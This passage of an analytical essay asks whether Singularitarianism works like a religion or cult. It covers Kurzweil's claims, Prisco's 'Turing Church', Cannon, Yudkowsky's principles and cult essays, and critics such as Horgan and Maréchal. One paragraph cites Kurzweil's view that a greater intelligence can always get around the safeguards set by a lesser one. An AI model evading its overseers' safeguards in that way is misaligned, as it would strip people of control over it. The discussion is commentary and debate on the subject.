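Only the first belief fits his description of a scientific analysis of the history of technology. The value judgment doesn't need that kind of support, and many people who have never heard of the Singularity share it. The claim about purpose does need some support, but a trend can't provide it. Rivers run to the sea, but that doesn't mean water exists to reach it. Likewise, evolution may have produced more and more intelligent creatures without that being its purpose.

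Kurzweil insists that even his expectation that the universe will wake up is not a matter of faith. In one of the book's dialogues, a woman called Molly asks him whether he believes in God. He replies that his only "leap of faith" is to believe that the universe exists. If she accepts that, he says, expecting it to wake up is "an informed understanding", based on the same science people use to know that it exists.

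But in the same chapter he repeats what he had told Lanier, that no test can settle whether anything is conscious. He is careful about machines, expecting them to be clever enough to persuade people that they are conscious but calling this "a political and psychological prediction, not a philosophical argument". He needed to be equally careful about the universe. If computers ever fill it, scientists could measure how much it computes, but by his own account they could not establish that it had woken up.

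The timing is also much less certain than he suggests when he tells Molly that the change will come soon. By his own figures, it could come before the end of the twenty-second century or take billions of years, depending on whether there is a way around the speed of light.

The email was therefore accurate if Kurzweil's "thesis" was only his forecast about computing, but not if it included the promise that his audience might not have to die, a large part of what he had come to San Francisco to promote.

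Kevin Kelly, who had discussed the Singularity with Kurzweil at length, gave the columnist a different reason for calling it a faith. "The remarkable thing about Ray is that he has no doubt," he said, adding that Kurzweil has an answer for every objection. Asked whether this was faith in the traditional sense, Kelly said, "Exactly." Having an answer to every objection is not a fault in itself, but a person can hold a belief based on evidence more firmly than the evidence allows. Gates had made the same complaint about Kurzweil's optimism, and distinguishing a belief's subject matter from its grounds does not answer it. Kurzweil would have to show that objections sometimes change his mind, and the generous way he grades his own predictions suggests that they rarely do.

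The column also contains better evidence for the motive claim than Gilder had. It quotes the documentary *Transcendent Man*, in which Kurzweil says that thinking about mortality makes him feel deeply sad and lonely, and adds, "So I go back to thinking about how I'm not going to die." This gives readers a reason to examine closely the inference from the price of computing to not dying.

Kurzweil has continued to discuss religious themes since then. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes him as saying that merging with AI is "a means to a higher end" and that death robs people of "transcendent moments". As before, he explains "transcendent" in ordinary terms. He means moments of making and enjoying creative work, expressing love and sharing a joke. In grief, he says, the parts of the brain that had learned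 to enjoy someone's company produce emptiness and pain instead.

The most religious words in the article, such as "salvation" and "messianism", are the reviewer's own. But the reviewer also thinks many of Kurzweil's long-range forecasts about computing power have been remarkably accurate, so a reader can find the religious description apt and still respect the forecasts.

### Prisco and the promises of religion

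Giulio Prisco accepted the comparison more fully than Kurzweil did. Prisco, a physicist, computer scientist and former senior manager at the European Space Agency, joined the Extropians' mailing list in the late 1990s. He has developed his position since his 2004 essay "Engineering Transcendence", and Digital Podcast describes it as a "third way" that combines "the aims of religion with the means of science".

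In *The Cosmic Visions of the Turing Church*, Prisco says that religion can give a society a sense of transcendent purpose, and that this is worth keeping. He thinks people turn to religion mainly because they fear death and want to see those they have lost again. Transhumanists, who believe that technology can overcome the limits of the human body and mind, usually talk about living longer or uploading their minds. Prisco says that this is not enough. It might help with the fear of death, but a cure for aging would do nothing for people whose loved ones have already died.

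A technology that did everything people want from religion would therefore have to bring back the dead. In a talk summarized in *Religion for the Cosmic Frontier*, Prisco (2014) suggests that mind uploading and "quantum archaeology", a speculative way of reconstructing dead people from the physical traces they left, could fulfill the religious promise of resurrection. He draws openly on Fyodorov, the Russian librarian whom Stross had named as an ancestor of Extropian thought.

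This explains well why somebody would want engineers to raise the dead. It also supports the modest conclusion that a few people should look into something so valuable if nobody has shown it to be impossible. But it gives no reason to think they will succeed, and Prisco's own belief is not modest. In a statement on #IAmTranshuman's *Giulio Prisco* page, he says he is persuaded that future humans will become "God-like" and "realize all the promises of religions", including resurrecting the dead. He calls this "God's plan for us". If he means that literally, he is giving a religious reason to expect resurrection, which goes beyond pursuing religious aims by scientific means.

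Resurrection is also the promise with the least scientific support. The details that made someone who they were are in the fine structure of the brain, which decays after death. Physicists generally think that information is never destroyed in principle, so a complete record of the present would be enough to work out the past. But part of that record leaves the Earth as light and heat, and only something faster than light could catch up with it. Any reconstruction would have to use the information that remained, and nobody knows whether that is enough to recover the events of one afternoon, let alone a mind.

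Prisco concedes a good deal to the motive claim when he explains why people want religion, and Max More concedes more when he describes himself. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a published dialogue, More says he was always dissatisfied with human limitations. In his early teens he was interested in what he calls, with some embarrassment, "psychic stuff". As he learned more science he stopped believing in that and in traditional religion, and "with those paths to any form of transcendence closed" he turned to the idea of transhumanity. Gilder's remark about a substitute for lost faith fits More fairly well, though it may have been unfair to Kurzweil. More wanted the transcendence that religion had offered, but he still disliked dogma.

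Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, argued that the movement had turned technological utopianism into a new religion. According to the Wikiwand article on Giulio Prisco, Prisco agreed but called it an "unreligion" that offers many of religion's benefits without its drawbacks.

Prisco may not be able to offer the comfort of religion without its dogma, because much of that comfort comes from certainty. A widow who is certain that she will meet her husband in heaven takes great comfort from that belief. She would get much less from hearing that a future civilization has some small chance of recovering him. Prisco could comfort her more by telling her it will happen, but he would then be asking her to believe more than the evidence supports, which is what singularitarians are accused of in the faith claim.

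### Cannon on blind faith and practical trust

Lincoln Cannon, then president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, thought faith could be more reasonable than this. In a 2011 *H+ Magazine* article, "The Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology", Matthew Bailey quickly assured readers that the Singularity is not a religion. Cannon (2011) agrees in his reply, *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, that the Singularity is not a religion in itself, but disagrees with Bailey about what being religious involves.

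Bailey had complained that many people have a blind faith that the Singularity will turn out well. Others, such as Kurzweil, trust that people can bring about a good outcome if they work to reduce the risks. Cannon accepted the distinction and preferred the second attitude, but thought Bailey was wrong to treat only the first as religious. He wrote that he considered himself religious and wanted "nothing to do with" blind faith. He tries to practice faith as a trust that takes account of how little people know about the future and how much they can do about it.

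This is a fair correction to the idea that religious people never weigh evidence. But practical trust mainly concerns how people act, while the faith claim is about what they believe. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will turn out well, and she and her colleagues could raise it to 15 percent. She has an excellent reason to go to work, and Cannon could call her attitude faith, but she still expects things to go badly. Someone who says the Singularity will happen and will be wonderful needs evidence for that, and a willingness to work for it is not evidence. Vinge's defense of "somewhat fideistic" entrepreneurs has the same limit, since optimism can help someone start a company without making its product possible.

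Cannon could easily accept the religious label because he and Bailey were using a broad definition from the *New Oxford American Dictionary*, which covered devotion to any pursuit of supreme importance as well as belief in superhuman powers. Cannon was delighted, since dictionary definitions of religion usually exclude him. But this definition would also make a sufficiently devoted chess player religious, so the comparison to religion in this sense means very little, whether a critic makes it or an advocate accepts it.

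Bailey also worried that other people would take the Singularity less seriously if advocates talked about it in religious terms. Cannon had "mixed feelings" about this. He agreed that such language puts off people who don't take religion seriously, but wrote that for those who do, "there is nothing more motivating". He suspected that the religious view would eventually win because of its effect on the people who held it. Both men may be right about different audiences. But language that makes people work harder for an idea has a drawback, because it is also likely to make them slower to give the idea up.

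Cannon returned to the subject in 2014 with his collection of quotations from Kurzweil, which he used as evidence for the "postsecularization hypothesis" that religion is evolving instead of dying out. He argued that Kurzweil, already a successful inventor for years, became widely known as a thinker only after he began to use what Cannon called "postsecular rhetoric".

Some of the quotations are weak evidence. One is about "God parameters", which is engineers' jargon for the settings, such as the mutation rate, that they choose before running an evolutionary algorithm. The order of events also doesn't show that spiritual language made Kurzweil famous. The New Republic describes the predictions in his first book, from 1990, as tepid compared with his later ones. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that humans would merge with machines and that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029,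 so readers might have come for the predictions or for the spiritual language in the title.

Cannon's collection shows that the religious language came from Kurzweil himself, not from his critics. It ends with *Transcendent Man*, in which Kurzweil asks whether God exists and answers "not yet", as he had when talking to Gates.

### The cost of accepting the label

Advocates who accept the religious label agree that their views resemble a religion but deny that this is a fault. The obvious objection is that this gives critics the admission they wanted. *Give Me That New Transhumanist Religion*, in First Things, calls transhumanism a "quasi religion" that uses science for purposes its method was never meant to serve, and offers a statement by Prisco as "a little proof". Prisco had said that he wanted transhumanist ideas to reach as many people as possible because they can provide meaning, peace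 and happiness, as the great religions have done.

Prisco's statement supports the words "quasi religion", but it is not evidence that transhumanists misuse science. To show that, the critic would have to find a scientific claim of theirs and explain what is wrong with it, whether or not Prisco had mentioned religion.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Geraci (2010) cites Kurzweil's call for a new religion as a sign that popular books about AI contain theology. He wants the public to debate that theology whether or not the books' predictions are accurate. He also credits writers like Kurzweil with "intellectual honesty" for stating their spiritual claims openly.

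Singularitarians who accept the religious label are open about something that critics have accused the movement of hiding. The journalist Bryan Appleyard wrote in *The Spectator* that the Singularity is a faith, and that its adherents conceal this "awkward fact" behind an analysis that gullible people might take for science. The charge of concealment hardly fits Kurzweil, who printed "we need a new religion" in a bestseller. But accepting the label doesn't answer Appleyard's second point, that the analysis isn't science. He quotes Andrew Blake, then managing director of Microsoft Research in Cambridge, as saying that there is "no scientific basis for any of this". That is too sweeping, since the trends in computing are real, though only data can show this.

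The label also encourages people to judge the Singularity as a religion. Kushner's profile of Kurzweil, *When Humans & Machines Merge*, quotes Lanier calling the Singularity "a new religion" and "a particularly kooky one at that". Lanier and Kurzweil used almost the same words. Once they agree on the description, they have to argue about whether it is a good religion, and older faiths have much more experience with that argument.

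Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* calls belief in the Singularity "not a mature faith". It argues that thoughtful monotheists struggle with the problems an all-powerful God raises, while engineers have simply imagined a supremely intelligent machine that shares their preferences.

Kurzweil avoids the oldest of those problems, why God allowed so much suffering, because his God doesn't exist yet. But the last part of the criticism has some force, since a conscious universe might not care about people, a problem that believers in an already good God don't have to solve. Kurzweil hopes that future AI will be tolerant and respect knowledge, and says the best way to make this likely is to encourage those values in society now. "If this sounds vague, it is," he writes. He adds that no purely technical strategy would work, since a greater intelligence can always get around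 the safeguards of a lesser one. Yudkowsky treats the same problem as one of design, which people must get right the first time.

A religious critic may also accept that the Singularity resembles a religion but say that Kurzweil has picked the wrong one. Michael Lindvall, a Presbyterian pastor in New York, told the columnist in 2011 that it was closer to Gnosticism, an early movement in which, as he put it, people "save themselves by being smart". One passage in Kurzweil's book fits this description well. He writes that people already have the means to live long enough to benefit from future treatments, but that most baby boomers won't live that long because they don't know what is happening in their bodies or what they could do about it. The comparison fails on secrecy, because Gnostics kept their knowledge for a select few and Kurzweil published his in books that anyone could buy.

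Accepting the likeness to religion may also make the failed-prophecy claim harder to answer. In the earlier example, someone who was 80 percent sure that the Singularity belonged with the failed prophecies gave it about an 11 percent chance of happening. If Kurzweil's talk of God makes her 95 percent sure, her estimate falls to about 3 percent.

She should shift her view that far only if she can learn something from the religious language about how he made the forecast. For computing, she learns almost nothing from it, because the charts would be the same if he had called his book *The Age of Efficient Machines*. She learns more from it about Prisco's idea of resurrecting the dead, which has no charts behind it and which Prisco describes as part of God's plan.

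The people who accepted the label most warmly also depended least on the forecast being right. Singularity Weblog's *Giulio Prisco on The Turing Church* describes Prisco as a singularitarian "who doesn't believe in the singularity", and Cannon wrote that he did not necessarily consider himself a singularitarian. Prisco's argument doesn't require machines to overtake people by 2045, and his resurrection could come thousands of years from now. Kurzweil has less room for delay because he has given dates.

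## Replies to the charge of passivity and cult behavior

Someone who expects the Singularity by 2045 may decide that the only thing left to do is stay alive and wait. Critics who make the conduct claim say that believers wait for rescue, defer to leaders such as Kurzweil, and evangelize. The accusation of passivity conflicts with the accusation of evangelism, so an advocate who shows that believers are active may only have shown that they are recruiting others.

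### Waiting for the machines

Advocates were worrying about passivity a year before MacLeod's novel put the joke about the Rapture in print. In August 1997, in a thread called *Singularity Passivity*, members of the Extropians' list discussed a complaint from Rick Knight, who had felt himself growing apathetic as he read about the Singularity. He felt this way because anyone who tried to imagine life after the Singularity was told that their imagination was too small, not because he hoped to be rescued. The idea of the Singularity as a horizon is the version least like the Rapture, but it can still make people passive, because there seems little point in planning for a world that nobody can picture.

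Max More warned against passivity in his 2002 dialogue with Kurzweil. He expected a Singularity himself, as a rapid surge that would take hard work and some luck. But he feared that people who longed for sudden salvation would hijack the idea, especially if they thought of it as an event that had a date and that other people's work made inevitable. He already saw a "distressing number" of people who wanted to live for centuries but apparently didn't exercise or eat well, because they trusted medicine to cure aging in time. He called them "Passive Singularitarians". He also criticized Vinge, whom he admired, for writing that the old rules might vanish in the blink of an eye. He thought this came close to encouraging belief in "a Future Rapture".

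This is more precise than most of what the critics wrote. The people More described were also acting against their own beliefs, since a cure for aging is no use to someone who dies before it arrives. The joke "The Singularity is my retirement plan," which one participant quoted with disgust in the LessWrong discussion *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)*, has the same problem. Someone who gives the Singularity a 10 percent chance of arriving before she retires has, by her own estimate, a 90 percent chance of needing a pension. Another participant defended the attitude behind the joke, arguing that even a slight chance of success should make people work harder, because they could no longer excuse themselves by saying they were going to die anyway.

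Kurzweil told More that he shared his "antipathy toward passive singularitarianism" because technology could go badly wrong on the way to the Singularity. But in the same reply he suggested that people may long for salvation because they are anticipating the Singularity. He also said that stopping technological progress was "essentially impossible", and compared legal and ethical obstacles to stones in a river. Kurzweil left people responsible only for how well the future went, although More wanted them to feel responsible for whether a good future came at all.

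Less than four months later, Yudkowsky accused Kurzweil of encouraging passivity. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a message to the SL4 list, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that Kurzweil met any suggestion of influencing the Singularity with "blank incomprehension". Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil reacted this way because he wanted to win the argument that the Singularity would happen. If Kurzweil admitted that some action would make a Singularity likelier or better, he would also be admitting that it might fail or go badly without that action. Yudkowsky wanted him to urge students into useful professions or pay for some research. Until he did, Yudkowsky would regard him as a man with an idea, not "a man with a cause".

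That was a little unfair to someone who had just told More to pay attention to the ethics. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, according to The New Atlantis, Kurzweil repeated his advice that people hold good values now so that future AI will share them. This advice gave the audience only a little to do.

Yudkowsky identified a real weakness in arguments from inevitability, but it doesn't defeat them, because an event can be inevitable while its outcome is open. Worley took this position in the early FAQ, which calls the Singularity inevitable and gives that as the reason to focus on making it safe.

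### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky had already tried to exclude passive believers by definition. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out nine principles, four that defined a Singularitarian and five that described what most Singularitarians were like. Under an older definition, a Singularitarian only had to advocate the idea that a singularity was coming. The principle of Activism replaced this with a definition under which a Singularitarian thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and works to that end". Yudkowsky gave rough scores of 25 percent for helping when a chance came up, 50 percent for looking for chances, and 80 percent for planning and creating them. He then conceded that for the time being activism might "consist simply of waiting for something to do".

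People who waited for rescue were no less passive after Yudkowsky stopped calling them Singularitarians, and critics were talking about believers in general. The principle is evidence of what the movement's founder admired, but not of how many people lived up to it.

Three other principles bear on the conduct claim. Under Ultratechnology, the Singularity is a natural event that people bring about by pressing buttons, not by chanting spells. Religious people could take part, but Yudkowsky asked them to mention their religious purpose at most once and to keep it out of the engineering. Under Independence, Yudkowsky, Vinge and the Singularity Institute had only the authority that other Singularitarians chose to grant them. If all the others died, the last Singularitarian would carry on alone. Under Intelligence, Yudkowsky wrote that he might be a fanatic but wouldn't be "a stupid fanatic". He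 promised to keep his sense of humor and never to excuse cloudy thinking because it served the cause.

Yudkowsky also wrote that the principles "surely are not articles of faith", and that people could challenge or renounce most of them without losing their status as Singularitarians. He was stricter about Ultratechnology, and wanted the others to regard anyone who violated it as "a poser". This isn't sinister, since a chess club can also turn away people who won't play chess. The exception in Independence for voluntary obedience is more of a problem, because followers of a religious leader usually obey voluntarily too. Yudkowsky seems to have known that Independence was mostly a hope, and called it "a potential rather than an actuality".

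Yudkowsky's activism could itself look like devotion. Under the principle of Apotheosis, he wrote that he was working to end all the suffering in the world, permanently, and so could look anyone squarely in the eye. He said he lived without the guilt that most people in rich countries feel. Many people get similar relief from religious service. Yudkowsky got it by working for the Singularity, while the passive believers More worried about were not doing that work.

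Worley's FAQ made similar claims about how Singularitarians behave. It said that most attach so little emotion to their beliefs that they have stopped using the word "belief". When they can't answer an objection, Worley wrote, they admit it and suggest that the critic do more research or wait until someone finds an answer. Worley declined to name any famous Singularitarians, on the grounds that they value ideas over people. The FAQ also said that they want to find people who can help, such as a programmer who might otherwise "die a starving artist in some gutter", rather than spread their ideas to everyone.

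Looking for programmers is closer to hiring than to evangelism, and admitting ignorance is a good habit. But a person can admit that she has no answer to an objection and still believe as firmly as before. Worley doesn't say that Singularitarians should become less confident while they wait for an answer.

### Why causes turn into cults

By 2007 Yudkowsky had a better reply, which did not depend on Singularitarians being unusual people. *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts with a news report that leading Wikipedia administrators had banned a productive user because one of them decided that anyone so productive must be a spy. Yudkowsky argues that if the report was true, the idea of an encyclopedia need not be to blame, because people naturally divide into insiders and outsiders, admire their leaders too much and defend their friends. Any group with an unusual goal will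 therefore drift toward cultishness unless its members keep resisting, just as a house in a hot climate warms up when somebody turns off the air conditioner. He adds that calling the cause "rationality" does not prevent this drift.

He concludes that people should ask how cultish a group is, and where, instead of asking whether it is a cult. He gives the example of science, where journals may be more likely to accept a paper by a famous author, and some hide authors' names from reviewers to counter this. Scientists can admit this problem without conceding that science is a cult.

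In *Cultish Countercultishness*, written later the same month, Yudkowsky (2007) applies the argument to his own movement. Online lists of the signs of a cult include traits also found in companies and political parties, such as hierarchy or distrust of outsiders' motives. An accuser can point to one item that fits, a defender can point to one that doesn't, and both claim to have won the argument. Yudkowsky wants people to check each characteristic separately, since a group that adores its favorite idea doesn't necessarily mistreat its members. He says that Singularitarianism is obviously not a full-blown cult with sleep deprivation, but that it could become one. One risk he names is that people may start to imagine that a powerful AI would agree with every nice thing anyone says about it.

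This is the strongest reply any advocate made to the conduct claim, because it treats the danger as real and shows where to look for it. It also separates how believers behave from whether their idea is true, since foolish people can follow a good idea.

But the essays can't show that their readers behave well. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that an evil guru would also produce an elaborate argument that his group was not a cult. In *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?*, Yudkowsky (2009) recalls that such accusations used to scare him because he could not look into his readers' minds to see why they agreed with him. One commenter on the first essay asked how anyone could tell the sound of a working "cult cooler" from a recording of one. A harmless group and a cult would both say that their members think for themselves, so outsiders learn very little from the claim.

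### What believers did

The best-known example of Singularitarian evangelism came from Singularity Utopia, who had called the Singularity the opposite of religion. The blog post *About #Singularity 2045* (2015) preserves the instructions for the Singularity 2045 campaign. At 20:45 on the first day of each month, supporters were to think about how different life would be in 2045, post photographs of clocks showing the time, and send friends or strangers the suggested message, "Nanobot revolution, AI aware, technological utopia: Singularity 2045." Brave supporters could also stop a stranger in the street.

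The campaign's fixed hour, repeated phrase and approach to strangers are all familiar from religion. But the campaign also told supporters to relax, and said that any time that day would do and that nobody had to take part every month. It also had a practical theory that greater awareness would bring more investment in technology and so an earlier Singularity. This theory is hard to reconcile with the campaign's certainty that the Singularity would come by 2045 at the latest, whatever anyone did.

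In the LessWrong discussion, one participant cited the campaign's Facebook group as proof that some supporters of the Singularity were acting "in a very religious fashion", and noted that Michael Anissimov and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey were among its administrators. Others replied that a group's creator could make people administrators without asking them. One thought the campaign was mostly the work of a single enthusiast and was willing to bet that nobody sent the monthly messages. Hundreds of people had joined the group, but that took only one click, and there is little sign that anyone performed the monthly ritual.

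It certainly didn't speak for a united church. On the same blog, Singularity Utopia called Yudkowsky the "grand howling buffoon" of AI scaremongering.

Later in the thread, a religious member listed ten ways in which LessWrong resembled an Abrahamic religion. Most were about beliefs, such as resurrection through freezing the dead, but two were about conduct: members treated people who disagreed as heretics and Yudkowsky's collected essays, the Sequences, as scripture. Another member replied that he had written many posts against freezing the dead and against a sudden intelligence explosion, and that readers had voted nearly all of them up. He added that the member with the third-highest score on the site rejected much of Yudkowsky's ethics. The religious member conceded that these two answers, unlike the rest, counted against calling the site a settled religion. They are only a few cases,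 however, and people who left because they felt unwelcome were not there to vote.

Accounts of Kurzweil's audiences are less flattering. The New Atlantis reported that the crowd at the 2009 Summit "eats it up" when he answered easy objections, and that people had come "for the man, not for the ideas". But the reporter couldn't know why they had come, and also quoted a Twitter user who was starting to think they could repeat Kurzweil's speech word for word, which sounds more like boredom than worship. In *The Singularity Cult* (2025), Horgan remembers debating Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit in front of "hundreds of true believers". But the organizers had invited Horgan as a token skeptic, and the audience laughed at his joke about having once become a cosmic computer while on drugs.

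The most damaging evidence concerns the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong and whose members are not all Singularitarians. Several people interviewed for Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* said that the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult, even though the Sequences include both of Yudkowsky's warnings against cults. The article credits him with staying out of community-building, surrounding himself with people who disagree with him and discouraging isolation. He seems to have kept to his principle of Independence fairly well. Some of his readers still wanted an authority, and a leader can't prevent that by refusing to act as one.

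Singularitarians' stated norms rebut the charge of cult behavior only if people follow them, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do. Researchers could study this without asking Singularitarians whether they belong to a cult.

| Accusation | What advocates wrote | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Passive waiting | A Singularitarian works for the Singularity | Whether people who expect it save and exercise less than similar people who don't |
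| Deference to leaders | Nobody has authority over the others | Whether readers rate an argument higher when Kurzweil's or Yudkowsky's name is on it |
| Evangelism | Look for helpers, not converts | How much time and money groups spend on recruiting, and how they treat people who leave |

The results would be informative only if compared with the same figures for political parties or technology startups, because Yudkowsky argues that every group drifts toward cult behavior.

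### Horgan stops laughing

Horgan wrote his 2025 essay because he no longer found the Singularity funny. In 2008 he had treated it as "a harmless cult for techies". ChatGPT then surprised him, and some of the richest men in the world, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, adopted versions of the idea while growing close to President Trump. Horgan now fears that they will damage the environment, deepen inequality and make a world war more likely.

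This argument barely depends on the religious comparison. Data centers would use just as much energy and water if their owners cared only about profit, and Horgan calls the cult a mutant form of capitalism. But one of his examples raises More's old worry again. Asked about climate change, Altman said it would not be particularly difficult to address "once we have a really powerful superintelligence". Altman is hardly passive, since his company is trying to build one, but a government that took his advice might put off cutting emissions until it was ready.

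No advocate seems to have published a reply to Horgan's essay. Yudkowsky's 2016 answer, that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalyzing people, would not address most of it, because Horgan now objects mainly to what powerful people do. An advocate could fairly complain that Horgan counts billionaires who never adopted the name as "Singularitarians" and leaves out Yudkowsky's fear of what their companies are building.

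Maréchal (2026) applies the charge to a stock offering in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, partly on the claim that the industry was close to creating superintelligence. Maréchal objects that people now treat it as settled that AI will transform work and politics and that everyone else "can only adapt". In 2002, Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about Kurzweil's curves, but he was speaking for people who wanted to help bring the Singularity about. His principles offered much less to anyone who wanted to stop it. He opposed banning or regulating even technologies he thought would lead to war, a principle he called Nonsuppression. Worley asked frightened readers of the FAQ to help make the work safe rather than block it.
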